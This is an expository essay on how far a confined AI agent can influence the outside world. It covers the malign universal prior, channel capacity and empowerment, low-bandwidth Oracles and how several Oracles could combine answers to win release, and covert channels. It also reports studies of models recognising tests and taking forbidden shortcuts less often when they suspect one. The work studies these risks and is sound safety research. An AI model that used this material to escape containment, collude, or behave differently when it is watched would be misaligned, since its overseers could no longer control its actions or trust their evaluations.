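Suppose the data so far is 0101 and only two programs produce it. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, and the other is 12 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 80%. In reality infinitely many programs fit any data, but the calculation has the same form.

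The method is attractive because of a guarantee that *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) derives for mixtures of this kind. On any data, the mixture's total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any one predictor in it by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on that predictor's initial weight.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could nevertheless be "malign", and Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, so it gives considerable weight to short programs that simulate entire universes. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules. He guesses that it would take between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and an instruction for reading off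 certain cells. By comparison, the data available to someone making an important decision might come to a million bytes or more.

Intelligent beings in such a universe could work out that somebody might be using the universal prior, and which cells a short program would be likely to read. If they took control of those cells, they could reproduce the data the user had already seen, so that their program kept its weight. Then, when the user was about to make an important decision, they could change the next digits to suit themselves. Xu argues that switching from accurate predictions to manipulated ones doesn't have to make the program longer, because the beings inside it decide to switch and nobody has to write that decision into the program.

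The guarantee about total error doesn't rule this out. Suppose the beings' program is two bits shorter than the only honest program and both have predicted perfectly so far. The beings' program then has 80% of the weight. If they falsify one crucial digit, the user gives the true digit a probability of 20%, an error of log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. After that, the honest program has all the weight, and the total error equals the maximum the guarantee allows.

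This would be real influence, but it would still depend on a causal path. To use the prior, the user's computer has to run the programs, including the one that simulates the beings. The beings' actions change the cells, the cells determine the program's output, and the output changes the prediction that the user reads. If we altered one of those cells, the prediction would change. The simulated beings are confined agents with an output channel. If identical beings existed in a real universe elsewhere, they would be like the program with the broken printer, whose copy has a working one.

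Control would also require a great deal of knowledge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so there are many versions of the universal prior. Sterkenburg notes that the probabilities two versions give to the same data can differ by any ratio. The beings would have to guess which version the user had chosen, as well as which decisions mattered and when.

It is doubtful whether they could know enough, because nobody can compute the universal prior. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converge on the universal prior's predictions, but a later approximation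 may be worse than an earlier one. Any computable rule for when to stop also makes the method less than universal.

The beings live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the exact prior either. They might be able to calculate an approximation, but any practical approximation has to limit how long programs run, and a program that simulates a whole universe is extremely slow. The beings would then have little or no weight in the approximations they can calculate, despite having plenty in the exact prior.

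Defenders reply that the beings need only a rough understanding of the user. For example, an expert on a panel of ten can guess what will make a government trust one adviser over the others without simulating the government. This seems right, but how rough the understanding can be depends on which approximation the user runs, and presentations of the argument tend not to specify this.

A related objection is that the beings are supposed to search for a user who can't exist in any universe that a program could simulate. AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a version of the universal prior to choose its actions, treats the world as something to act on from outside, much as a person treats a video game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of those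 environments can contain it.

Some researchers have responded by defining versions of AIXI that use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Such an agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, although it still assumes unlimited computing power. A more direct fix is to have the agent predict its own actions with the universal prior, as if they were more data. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. Their proof relies on an adversary choosing the actions, and they don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

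The mismatch between the user and the prior may even help the simulated beings. The universal prior doesn't assume that the data come from a machine built to make predictions, so an honest program that simulates our universe needs extra bits to pick out that machine's data from everything else that happens. The beings would be interested only in machines that inform decisions, so their program makes part of this selection without extra bits. A predictor built on the assumption that it is a physical machine in the world it predicts wouldn't give them that advantage.

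In practice, the beings' influence would depend on which programs the user's computer runs, and for how long. If it stops every program before simulated life can evolve, there is no causal path from the beings to the prediction, however much weight their universe has in the ideal prior.

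## How many outcomes the agent's messages can select

When a causal path runs from a confined agent to the outside, the amount of information the path can carry limits how many different outcomes the agent can select. The program in the locked room prints one of two words, so it can convey at most 1 bit a day to the operator. Less information reaches the bridge because, in the earlier example, the town builds it 90% of the time after a "yes" and 20% of the time after a "no". Someone who inferred the word from whether the bridge was built would sometimes be wrong.

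To find the capacity of a channel, we calculate the mutual information between its input X and its output Y for every set of probabilities p(x) with which a sender might use the inputs, and take the largest value:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

The channel from the slip to the bridge has a capacity of about 0.40 bits per decision, which the program reaches by printing "yes" about 52% of the time. If the town faced a thousand such decisions, a good enough code could convey nearly 400 bits with hardly any errors, and no code could reliably convey more.

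Capacity has a direction, unlike mutual information, which is the same both ways. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in *Empowerment* (2005) that capacity assumes a sender with complete control over the input. Setting the level of a barometer's mercury doesn't change the weather, so the capacity from the mercury to the weather is zero.

### A kettle and a merger

An agent that can send b bits can choose among at most 2^b messages. If everything else stays the same, each message leads to one outcome, so the agent can select among at most 2^b outcomes. There may be fewer, because several messages can lead to the same outcome.

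When circumstances vary, an agent that always picks the best message can make a target outcome at most 2^b times as likely as it would be if the agent picked messages at random. This is because whenever some message would hit the target, a random choice picks that message with probability at least 1/2^b. Suppose the program in the lottery sets only the last of the six digits and a machine generates the other five. The last digit has ten possible values, or 3.3 bits, so the program can raise Alice's chance of winning from one in a million to one in 100,000. Setting two digits would raise it to one in 10,000.

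Neither limit restricts how large an outcome is. Suppose the operator asks whether to put the kettle on, and later whether their company should go ahead with a merger. Each answer carries at most 1 bit, but a "yes" to the first question heats a litre of water, while a "yes" to the second may combine two companies and put thousands of people out of work. The difference comes from what the operator is able and willing to do with the answer. If the board was evenly split, doubling the probability of the merger is enough to make it certain.

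The single bit does restrict how much detail the program can choose. The program can choose between this merger and no merger, but other people have already settled the partner, the price and the date. To choose among 8 partners, 16 prices and 4 dates, it would need 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 bits. The number of bits depends on how many options there are, not on how important they are, so choosing wallpaper from a book of 512 patterns also takes 9 bits.

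### Empowerment

Klyubin and his co-authors used channel capacity to measure how much an agent could do in a given situation, and called the result empowerment. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to what its sensors register afterwards:

empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ).

Here A₁, …, Aₙ are the actions, starting at time t, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a second paper by the same three researchers, gives the example of an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step the agent can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, and its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of that number.

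| Steps | Possible sequences of actions | Cells within reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 bits |

Most of the sequences are redundant. Going left and then up leads to the same cell as going up and then left, and empowerment counts only distinct results.

An immovable box on the grid can reduce the five-step figure to 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent can push the box, the figure rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. This extra empowerment disappears if the sensor doesn't register the box, even though the agent still pushes it.

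Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment using a channel from an agent's actions to its own sensors, which is a drawback for studying confinement. They accept that a neurosurgeon might see you making a particular neuron fire, and that this adds nothing to your empowerment if you never perceive the result. By the same definition, an output-only system has no empowerment over the people who read its printouts. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) instead ends the channel at the true state of the environment, whether or not the agent observes it. Measuring a confined agent's influence requires a channel like this, which ends at something outside the confinement.

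An agent's empowerment also depends on where it is. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) describes a small grid with two rooms and a river. In one room the agent moves wherever it chooses, in the other every action sends it to a random cell, and in the river the current carries it downstream whatever it does. The agent has the same four actions everywhere, but they affect its next position only in the first room. Its empowerment in the river is zero even though it could predict exactly where it will be next.

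### Having options and using them

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one. The full tank makes more destinations possible, even if the car never leaves the garage. Likewise, a program whose printer can print any one of a thousand words has about 10 bits of capacity, even if it only ever prints "hello".

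Measuring what the agent actually does creates a different problem, because the result can be low even when the agent is sure to get what it wants. *Active Inference* (2026) borrows an example from Polani about a footballer with the ball. The player could send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal a player who wants to score has only one sensible option. The player's actual empowerment is therefore low just when they are surest of scoring. Similarly, if a program's goal is to have a footbridge built and it always prints "yes", the mutual information between its output and the bridge is zero because the output never varies. Yet the program would have printed "no" if its goal had been to have no bridge.

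*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) therefore compares capacity with how often an agent achieves its goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven on-off switches and blocks every move towards a goal, the person can flip one switch or none at each move. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possibilities, or 9 bits, but the person cannot reach any goal. If the robot freezes the switches and allows moves towards the goals, the person succeeds every time. The capacity falls to 3.7 bits, because only 13 histories are possible, in which the person reaches one of the four goals at one of the three moves or reaches none. A robot built to maximise the person's empowerment would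 therefore enable the switches and block the goals.

The example is deliberately extreme. In 50,000 randomly generated situations, capacity had an average rank correlation of 0.58 with a score for how well the agent could reach its goals. So capacity tracked control moderately well, but not closely enough to stand in for it. These situations even favoured agreement between the two, because every outcome was a possible goal.

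But control does require capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an agent that can reach any of N mutually exclusive goals without fail must have a channel with a capacity of at least log₂ N bits. Less reliable agents need less. With two goals and an average success rate p above one half, the minimum is 1 − H₂(p), where H₂ is the entropy of a two-valued variable. The footbridge program succeeds 90% of the time when its goal is a bridge and 80% when its goal is no bridge, an average of 85%, so it needs at least 0.39 bits. Its channel has a capacity of 0.40 bits, just above that minimum.

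Enough capacity doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may send the wrong messages or the channel may mix up their effects. In another of the paper's examples, a person pursues one of two goals, and an interface delivers it 90% of the time. If somebody swaps the two results, the outcomes still carry 0.9 bits of information about the person's goal, but the success rate drops to zero.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

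The number of messages an agent needs also depends on how much the outside world varies. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, presents this as a game. A disturbance selects a row of the table below, and then a regulator, which knows the row, selects a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
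| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

If the regulator's target is a, it answers disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ, and gets a every time. It could get b or c just as reliably, so it passes both the robustness test and the changed-goal test. Without response γ, it cannot get a when disturbance 3 occurs. If α is its only response, the disturbance alone determines the outcome.

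In general, if no outcome appears twice in the same column, a regulator with c responses to r disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. Measured in bits, this is Ashby's law of requisite variety:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses.

If a regulator has only three responses to nine disturbances, at least three different outcomes will occur. A press photographer whose subjects need twenty different combinations of exposure and distance must have a camera with at least twenty settings. Fewer responses are enough if one response deals with several disturbances, as when a well-insulated house needs the same heating in many kinds of weather. Ashby concludes that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel.

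Suppose a dam has eight gate settings, and each day's weather makes exactly one of them right, with all eight equally likely. A program that prints one of two words, each standing for a fixed setting, can pick the right setting on only a quarter of days, even with a perfect forecast. It needs 3 bits a day to be right every day. But if the dam's keeper watches the weather and adjusts the gates, the program needs only one bit to control whether the reservoir stays high or low, as long as the keeper accepts the level it chooses.

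Ashby describes the same arrangement, in which a controller chooses the target and a regulator deals with the disturbances. The regulator supplies the variety the law requires, and the controller needs only enough capacity to specify which target it has chosen. The letter asking a caretaker to keep the pipes from freezing works the same way. Low capacity therefore limits how many targets a confined agent can choose between, but not how reliably someone else can achieve the chosen one.

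This makes one of Ashby's applications doubtful. He argued that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the claim needed testing. One man can personally correct only a limited number of disturbances, but a dictator whom millions obey can set targets and leave the corrections to them.

### The low-bandwidth Oracle

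Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting capacity as a safety measure. They assume the worst case, in which the Oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and has at least one answer that would eventually lead people to release it. An Oracle free to print anything would print that answer. One of their two designs, the low-bandwidth Oracle, can choose only from a list of permitted answers, none of which should lead to its release. The other, the counterfactual Oracle, can give answers of any length, but the design changes what it can gain from them.

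The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". The list could also name companies on a stock exchange. The Oracle would pick one and earn a reward based on how its shares do over the following week, from 0 for the worst performer to 1 for the best. With 32 companies, each answer carries at most 5 bits. To allow more general answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

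The reward also has to be episodic, meaning that the Oracle tries to maximise only the reward for its next answer. An Oracle that tried to maximise later rewards too might give a series of answers that are safe one at a time but dangerous together.

Using several Oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They ask one Oracle for the first 5 bits of the answer and another for the last 5. Each Oracle chooses from 32 messages that the designers consider safe, but the operator reads the two halves together as one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages. Nobody has established that those longer messages are safe, and safe halves don't guarantee a safe whole, just as two inoffensive words can make an offensive phrase. If the designers can't judge the first half until they have the second, both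 Oracles could also gain more by contributing to a message that gets them released than by answering correctly.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow the two-part question only if the designers can check the first Oracle's answer, reward that Oracle and shut it down before they run the second. This removes the first Oracle's reason to cooperate with the second, but the operator still receives 10 bits.

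The design protects against release, which is a narrower aim than preventing large effects. If the question is about a merger, "yes" and "no" may both be safe in this sense, even though either answer could have large effects. The length of the shortest dangerous message also seems hard to estimate without considering the question, because a reader who has already prepared a drastic action may need only one word to go ahead.

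### A year of answers

Small answers add up quickly. The table shows the total for one answer a day over 365 days, and the equivalent length of text at 4.75 bits per character, which is enough to pick out any of 26 letters or a space. An efficient code could fit in more text, because English is fairly predictable.

| Permitted answers | Bits per answer | Bits per year | Characters of text |
|---|---|---|---|
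| "Yes" or "no" | 1 | 365 | 76 |
| "Yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 1.58 | 579 | 121 |
| List of 32 | 5 | 1,825 | 383 |
| List of 1,024 | 10 | 3,650 | 767 |

Even the yes-or-no program has 2³⁶⁵, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹, possible sequences of answers over a year, but it couldn't choose freely among them if it also had to keep the operator's trust. Suppose the operator can check the answers to 19 questions in 20, and the program answers all of those accurately. It then has a free choice on about 18 days a year, which leaves 18 bits, or 262,144 combinations. The operator also decides what to ask, and so sets the alternatives the program chooses between.

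The answers can serve a single plan only if two conditions hold. When the program chooses Monday's answer, its objective must include what Tuesday's answer will achieve, and Monday's answer must still make a difference on Tuesday. Episodic rewards are meant to remove the first condition. The second depends on the outside world, where people remember answers and structures such as bridges last.

These totals count only the channel the designers intended. Anything else that depends on the program and affects the outside, such as one of Lampson's covert channels, adds to the real capacity. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although their developer had meant to isolate them.

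An unintended signal with four distinguishable values could carry up to 2 extra bits with each answer, raising the yes-or-no program's yearly maximum from 365 bits to 1,095. Designers who want to let out at most 5 bits a day, but suspect they have missed a channel of that size, should therefore permit 8 possible answers instead of 32.

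## What the agent must know about the outside

Within the limit that capacity sets, an agent's control depends on whether it knows which message leads to which outcome. In the footbridge example, the word on the slip shifts the chance of a bridge by 70 percentage points. Let q be the probability that the program has the effects of the two words the right way round. The program's goal then changes the chance of a bridge by

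70 × (2q − 1) percentage points.

A program that is right three times in four gets 35 points, half as many as one that is always right, although the channel has the same capacity in both cases.

A longer list of messages requires more knowledge. Suppose each of 32 messages leads to a different one of 32 outcomes. To bring about one particular outcome, the agent needs only the 5 bits that specify which message leads to it. To be ready for any of the 32 goals, it must know which message leads to each outcome. There are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to match 32 messages with 32 outcomes, so specifying the right one takes about 118 bits. An agent that knows the message for only one outcome succeeds if that outcome is its goal, but it fails the changed-goal test.

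### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that act over many steps. They make these assumptions:

1. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
2. Some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other.
3. The probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes.
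4. The agent has at least two actions and doesn't choose between them at random.
5. The agent can pursue goals that consist of up to n steps in order, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.

The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent on every such goal:

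probability that the agent succeeds ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable probability of success.

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as any agent could. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can estimate each P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table shows this maximum error when the true probability is 90%.

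| Steps in the longest goals (n) | δ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.1 | 4.5 points |
| 101 | 0.9 | 13.4 points |
| 901 | 0.9 | 4.5 points |
| 10,001 | 0.1 | 0.4 points |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must contain an accurate model if it achieves that rate on long enough goals.

The proof recovers the model by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose the footbridge program prints "yes" for ten towns in turn, and each town then has a 90% chance of building its bridge. The program must commit at the start to one of two goals: that at most r towns build, or that more than r do. If r is 8, "more than 8" is the better choice, with a 74% chance of success. If r is 9, "at most 9" is better, with a 65% chance. An observer who sees a perfect program switch from "more than r" to "at most r" between 8 and 9 can calculate that the probability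 of building after a "yes" is between 84% and 93%, without looking inside the program. With a hundred towns, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the regret bound. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

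The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate results. If the footbridge program makes one decision and pursues only the immediate result, it will print "yes" whether the chances of a bridge after the two words are 90% and 20% or 51% and 49%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices. The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for something that happens one time in a thousand could be wrong by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the true value. The theorem also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not whether the agent uses it to plan.

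Confined agents usually see little of the outside, and many AI systems choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. The proof for random choices requires δ to be less than one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, even though its choices reveal nothing about what it knows.

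The extension to limited observation is more surprising because it covers even an agent that observes nothing. Cifuentes explains that the goals used in the proof only require the agent to judge at the start which of two alternatives is more likely. It can then move at random until it reaches the states it needs, and it may never find out that it has succeeded. But it has to know the probabilities to make that first judgment well. An output-only system that reliably achieved such goals would therefore contain a model of the outside, and the information in that model would have to come from its builders or the data they gave it.

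This result depends on the goals being about the true state of the world. If they are about what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, the agent can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world. The result might also be false if the agent is penalized for taking too long. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is a problem outside a simulation because nobody can undo a demolition or make an operator forget an answer.

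### Does a good regulator need a model?

An older theorem seems to reach the same conclusion with far weaker assumptions. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that ...". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof establishes this only for regulators that are not needlessly complicated. The proof also uses a very weak sense of "model". Richens and colleagues object that a regulator that responds to every state in the same way could count as a model. For example, if a house were so well insulated that it needed the same heating in all weather, a heater left on would count as a model of the weather.

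Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, but they change what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if the agent and its environment, once in some set of acceptable combined states, never leave it. For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. Within such a set, the furnace might be on only when the room is between 19°C and 23°C, and off only when it is between 21°C and 25°C. An observer can then treat "on" as the thermostat's belief that the room is in the first range and "off" as its belief that the room is in the second. Whenever the switch flips, the attributed belief changes consistently with how the room behaves.

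The theorem shows that an observer can always interpret a good regulator like this, but not that the interpretation is useful. Virgo and colleagues contrast a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore one belief, roughly that the door is somewhere it will stay open, with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

In *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), Ruffini instead counts a regulator as containing a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world. The more the regulator simplifies what the world does, the more likely it is that the two share more than a little information. Ruffini also describes the internal model principle, a stricter result from control theory. For linear systems, a controller that cancels a disturbance perfectly must contain a copy of whatever generates the disturbance. For example, the integral cruise control described earlier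 can cancel the effect of a constant slope because it can hold a constant correction.

A confined agent may keep one quantity steady without knowing anything about the outside, but it needs detailed knowledge of the outside to be able to achieve many different long-term goals.

### Knowing what happens and knowing what an action would do

Some confined agents receive plenty of data about the outside but have never acted on it. Suppose the operator of an input-only program types in two facts every day: whether there is a flag flying over the town hall and whether the market is open. Over several years the program sees these frequencies:

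| | Market open | Market closed |
|---|---|---|
| Flag up | 40% | 10% |
| Flag down | 10% | 40% |

Perhaps the caretaker puts the flag up on half of all days, and the stallholders come on 80% of the days when they see it and 20% of the days when they don't. Or perhaps the stallholders decide first and open on half of all days, and the caretaker puts the flag up on 80% of market days and 20% of other days. Both explanations produce exactly the frequencies in the table.

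Now suppose the operator gives the program a printer and the goal of getting the market to open. If the program uses the printer to get the caretaker to put up the flag, the probability of a market is 80% under the first explanation but stays at 50% under the second. Another thousand days of the same records would make the frequencies more precise without favouring either explanation.

The program might be able to settle the question if it knew when the flag went up and when the stalls opened, or if it had a report of a day when a visitor put the flag up as a joke. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations sometimes rules out some causal directions. The program could also learn by trial if it saw the results of its own requests.

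Richens and colleagues observe that their theorem leaves a similar question open. If two features of the environment change in the same time step, almost any transition probabilities are compatible with a causal arrow in either direction between them. The agent can still plan perfectly, because it knows what its own actions do to both features. A program that has only read records lacks that knowledge, because the records contain none of its own actions.

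### How much can an agent infer from very little?

Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" gives an extreme answer. People on a cleverer version of Earth receive pictures from another universe, one bit at a time, through changes in the brightness of stars. The people stand for a confined AI, and the senders for its slower operators. From a few pictures, physicists work out much of that universe's physics, and later generations work out the senders' psychology. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen three frames of a falling apple.

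The argument rests on the fact that twenty well-chosen bits could, in principle, pick out one hypothesis in a million, and a single picture can contain millions of bits.

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, replies that most of those bits repeat each other. The first few frames of a falling apple may reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions and that they accelerate, but the 21st adds almost nothing to the first 20. The frames also fit many theories. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against Newton's theory, because they don't visibly move towards each other. Their attraction is so weak that a light breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, he needed a 160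 kg ball, a very sensitive balance and protection from draughts.

titotal illustrates the argument with a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics. No amount of intelligence could extract general relativity from them, because the programs that drew them didn't include it. An agent in a simulation would have to take seriously any physics that somebody could program.

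Some of the disagreement depends on what "considering a hypothesis" means. titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, and the criticisms of that claim are convincing. Listing general relativity among countless other possibilities is much easier, but it wouldn't help an agent steer. Theories that fit the same frames can predict different effects from the same output, so the agent needs evidence that distinguishes between them. Even in the story, physicists have to make major changes to a theory that fitted the first two pictures once they see the third.

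But the apple is a poor guide to what real systems can infer because, as titotal accepts, no real AI would have so little to work with. Language models learn from text that describes gravity, bridges, markets and the people who run computers, and much of it reports experiments other people have done. A model can learn from this text that flags don't attract stallholders without ever putting up a flag. It can't learn from the text, though, which of the many situations described there it is currently in, and in particular whether anybody outside will act on its answer.

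### Can language models tell a test from real use?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell records of 413 tests from records of 333 real conversations. Each model's score is the probability that it gives a higher "test" rating to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Anthropic's scores, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.89, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

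These figures measure what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Being asked may make a model suspicious, and it might not answer honestly. Li and colleagues also found that the scores depended partly on which model had written the replies in a conversation, although this should be irrelevant.

A score of 0.89 can also leave a model unsure about any one conversation. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests but also mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests, and that one conversation in a thousand is a test. When the model classifies a conversation as a test, it is right only about 0.4% of the time. If half of its conversations are tests, it is right 80% of the time. To know whether its answers have real effects, a model therefore needs some idea of how often people test it, as well as the ability to recognise signs of a test.

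A model can detect more than its output shows. The 2026 study *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from real ones at some stage of processing. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

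An agent can recognise a test without knowing what to do about it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared whether six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 23% of real ones, yet all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

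This seems to be because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, and 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the task. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered it. A model that tries to score well but misunderstands the scoring is in the same position as the footbridge program that has its two words mixed up.

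*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in a small experiment on a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. The task tempted the model to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's.

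### Keeping the agent ignorant

If an agent needs knowledge to steer the outside world, its designers could try to withhold that knowledge. The most thorough way would be to raise the agent in a simulation that contains no human data, as in Chalmers's proposal for a leakproof singularity. If the simulated world has its own physics and no people, the agent can learn little about our world beyond what the simulation's design reveals about its designers. But the agent couldn't say whether a footbridge will hold forty tonnes until somebody told it about steel and our gravity. It could still work on questions that don't depend on our world, such as whether a theorem has a proof. This approach is no use for today's language models, which learned about people before anyone confined them.

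A more modest aim is to keep a model from knowing whether a conversation is real. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with identifying details removed and simulates how a new model would behave in them. According to Infobae, models can still notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses, and an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

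Realistic tests help people predict how a model will behave, but they do less to prevent steering. If an agent is unsure whether anybody will act on its answer, it can choose the answer that would have the best effect if somebody did. The uncertainty deters it only if giving that answer in a test would leave it worse off.

Designers could also let an agent learn about everything except its operators. An overseer would examine each computation the agent wanted to run and refuse any whose result would make the operators' reactions easier to predict. But useful answers contain information about the people who find them useful. For example, to design a bridge that a town will accept, the agent has to work out what the town accepts. The agent also learns from each refusal that the forbidden computation had something to do with the operators. And an agent may need very little knowledge to have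 a large effect, as when an evenly split board is waiting for its "yes" or "no" on a merger.

Another design would leave the agent's knowledge of people intact but give it a false belief about itself. *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box* (SilentCal, 2018) imagines an Oracle that is certain its outputs affect nothing. It still answers accurately because that is its goal, whether or not anyone reads the answers. By Bayes' theorem, evidence can't change a probability of exactly zero, so the Oracle would have to explain any apparent effects in some other way. If its "yes" led a town to build a footbridge and a later question mentioned the bridge, the Oracle might conclude that the town had consulted another AI just like it.

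That conclusion creates its own risk, because an Oracle that believes in a twin with real influence might do whatever it wants the twin to do, as in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. SilentCal expects an Oracle that follows causal decision theory not to do this, but describes the whole proposal as probably wrong. The belief also doesn't make the answers safe, because people still read and act on them. And it would have to govern every part of the system, since a component that tries things at random and repeats whatever works could learn to exploit the Oracle's effects on the world without having any beliefs about them.

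## What feedback adds and how much of it is needed

An agent's model of the outside goes out of date unless new observations correct it. Suppose the town has built its footbridge and put a gate at one end, which passers-by leave open or shut. Every evening the operator types in whether the gate is open. The program compares the report with its goal of a shut gate and prints "change" or "leave". The operator walks to the bridge and follows the printed instruction. The next evening's report gives the gate's new position, and the cycle repeats.

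If the operator stops reporting, the program loses all its control over the gate. It keeps all its influence, because the slip still determines whether the operator moves the gate. Suppose passers-by leave the gate open on half of all evenings. If the program prints "change" every evening, the operator shuts the gate when it is open and opens it when it is shut, so it still ends up open half the time. Printing "leave" every evening, or mixing the two words, gives the same result.

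### A limit on what each bit can add

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, turn this observation into a theorem by treating control as a reduction in entropy. Let X be the state of the outside before the controller acts, and let C be the action it chooses. Then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

ΔH(closed) is how many bits of uncertainty a controller with feedback removes. ΔH(open) is the most that a single action could remove without observation, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the chosen action.

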